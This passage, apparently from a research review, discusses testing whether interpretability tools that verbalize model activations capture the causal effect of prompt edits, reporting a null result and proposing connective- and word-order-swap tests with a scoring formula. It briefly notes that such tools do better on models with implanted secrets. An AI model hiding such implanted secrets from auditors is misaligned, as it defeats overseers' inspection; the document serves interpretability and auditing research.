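None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B. For short transcripts, the researchers tried supplying NLA explanations of every token, but this didn't help either. The result deserves some weight because several of the researchers had developed the oracles and NLAs they were testing.

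The predicting models used the explanations. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of claims where the edit mattered and 10% of claims where it did not, mostly to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it did not, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues examined the explanations to find the reason. The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behavior, but almost never stated that the first caused the second. Among 479 claims where such a connection existed, the explanations stated it for only three. A list of SAE features also omits these connections.

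In one failed prediction, Gemma was asked to write an introduction for a tabloid headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected", and it wrote a story about secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity. The explanation at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predicting model wrongly predicted that the change would not matter. In another case, a comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", it remained a comedy. This edit changes the genre of a text that the model has not yet written, so researchers could use cases like this to test explanations of discourse-level properties. For example, if an explanation at "hooked" mentioned a dark turn, they could check whether changing the word removed it.

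The null result is limited because each question came with an already informative transcript. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do either, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues also leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to report it. They argue that tools do better on models with implanted secrets because a secret word shows up as content that doesn't belong in the text, whereas the cause of ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt.

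NLAs might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, even if they can't decide between them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviors from the NLA paper without their causes and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predate the paper, for likely explanations. For every behavior, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the replies in foreign languages, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 in 3 of 10. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced the details they included. Even so, the result weakens the argument that only an NLA would have led researchers to the faulty data.

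### Changing a connective or the order of a text

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations of activations reflect a controlled change in a discourse relation. The closest is Jakkli and colleagues' experiment on the reasons for backtracking, which used 15 edited chains of reasoning. An older test checks the explanations that a model writes about its own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it by inserting random adjectives into a text. The test is informative only when the insertion changes the model's answer, in which case the new explanation should mention the inserted word. The same test could work for a connective, as long as the researcher checks that changing it affects the model's behavior.

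Miao and Kan's pairs with different connectives would be a good source of material, but their prompts list both continuations, so an explanation could copy the right one. A test of explanations should leave the options out. An invented pair could read:

> The night bus is often empty, so the council's decision on Monday
>
> The night bus is often empty, yet the council's decision on Monday

The activation to explain is the one at "Monday", where roughly the last five tokens are the same in both versions. The explanation should indicate that the decision will probably go against the bus in the "so" version and probably favor it in the "yet" version. An explanation that mentions only a contrast might just reflect the word "yet".

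Changing the order avoids this problem, because both versions contain the same words:

> The night bus is expensive but useful, so the council should
>
> The night bus is useful but expensive, so the council should

The first version suggests keeping the bus and the second suggests cutting it. They have the same topic, vocabulary, genre and connectives, and both contain a concession. Only the direction of the concession differs, so an explanation such as "weighs the costs and benefits of a bus service" would be true of both and fail the test.

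A judge who doesn't know which version an explanation belongs to could record whether it states the meaning r_A of the first version or the meaning r_B of the second. With m(z, r) = 1 if explanation z states r and 0 otherwise, the score for a pair is

D = ½ [m(z_A, r_A) − m(z_A, r_B) + m(z_B, r_B) − m(z_B, r_A)]

D is 1 if each explanation states only the meaning of its own version and 0 if both state the same thing, so a verbalizer can't score well by predicting a cut every time. This check is needed because verbalizers tend to repeat certain content, such as the frequent mentions of "book" in Blasi Núñez and colleagues' experiments.

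The test also needs pairs in which only the wording changes, such as "so" replaced by "therefore". Li and colleagues found that rewording a verbalizer's prompt without changing its meaning could lower the verbalizer's accuracy. Researchers should therefore keep the prompt fixed and measure how much explanations vary for other reasons. As an invented example, suppose the stated relation changes in 60% of pairs that reverse the meaning, 25% of pairs that only reword it, and 20% of cases where the verbalizer describes the same activation twice. Most of the variation under rewording would then be random, and about 35 of the 60 percentage points would reflect the change in meaning.

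A verbalizer could pass the tests so far by recovering the text and interpreting it itself. To test whether it reads the model's own interpretation, researchers should have the model continue each passage several times and note whether the bus is kept or cut. When the model misreads the concession, an explanation based on the text and one based on the model's interpretation predict opposite continuations. Such errors should not be hard to find in smaller models. If a model misread 10% of 400 passages, there would be 40 cases to compare. If the explanations matched the model's continuations in most of these cases, that would be much better evidence that the verbalizer reads the model's interpretation than any number of correct explanations of passages the model had understood.

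Researchers could then edit the explanations, as in the reward experiment. For the first version, they might change "the usefulness outweighs the expense" to "the expense outweighs the usefulness", reconstruct a vector from each explanation, and add the difference, Δ, to the activation at "should". The edit must not contain "keep" or "cut", since it might then just promote that word. This edit only swaps two words, and Denamganaï argues that a reconstructor tends to give nearly identical sentences nearly identical vectors. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ would enlarge even a tiny, mostly random difference to the chosen strength. The researchers should therefore report the size of Δ before rescaling and compare it with the difference that a harmless paraphrase produces.

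If the model's continuations change with the order of the adjectives but the explanations don't, the verbalizer may have omitted the relation, or the activation at "should" may not contain it. A probe trained on the same activations to predict which conclusion the argument supports could help decide between these. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations contain the information and the verbalizer has left it out.
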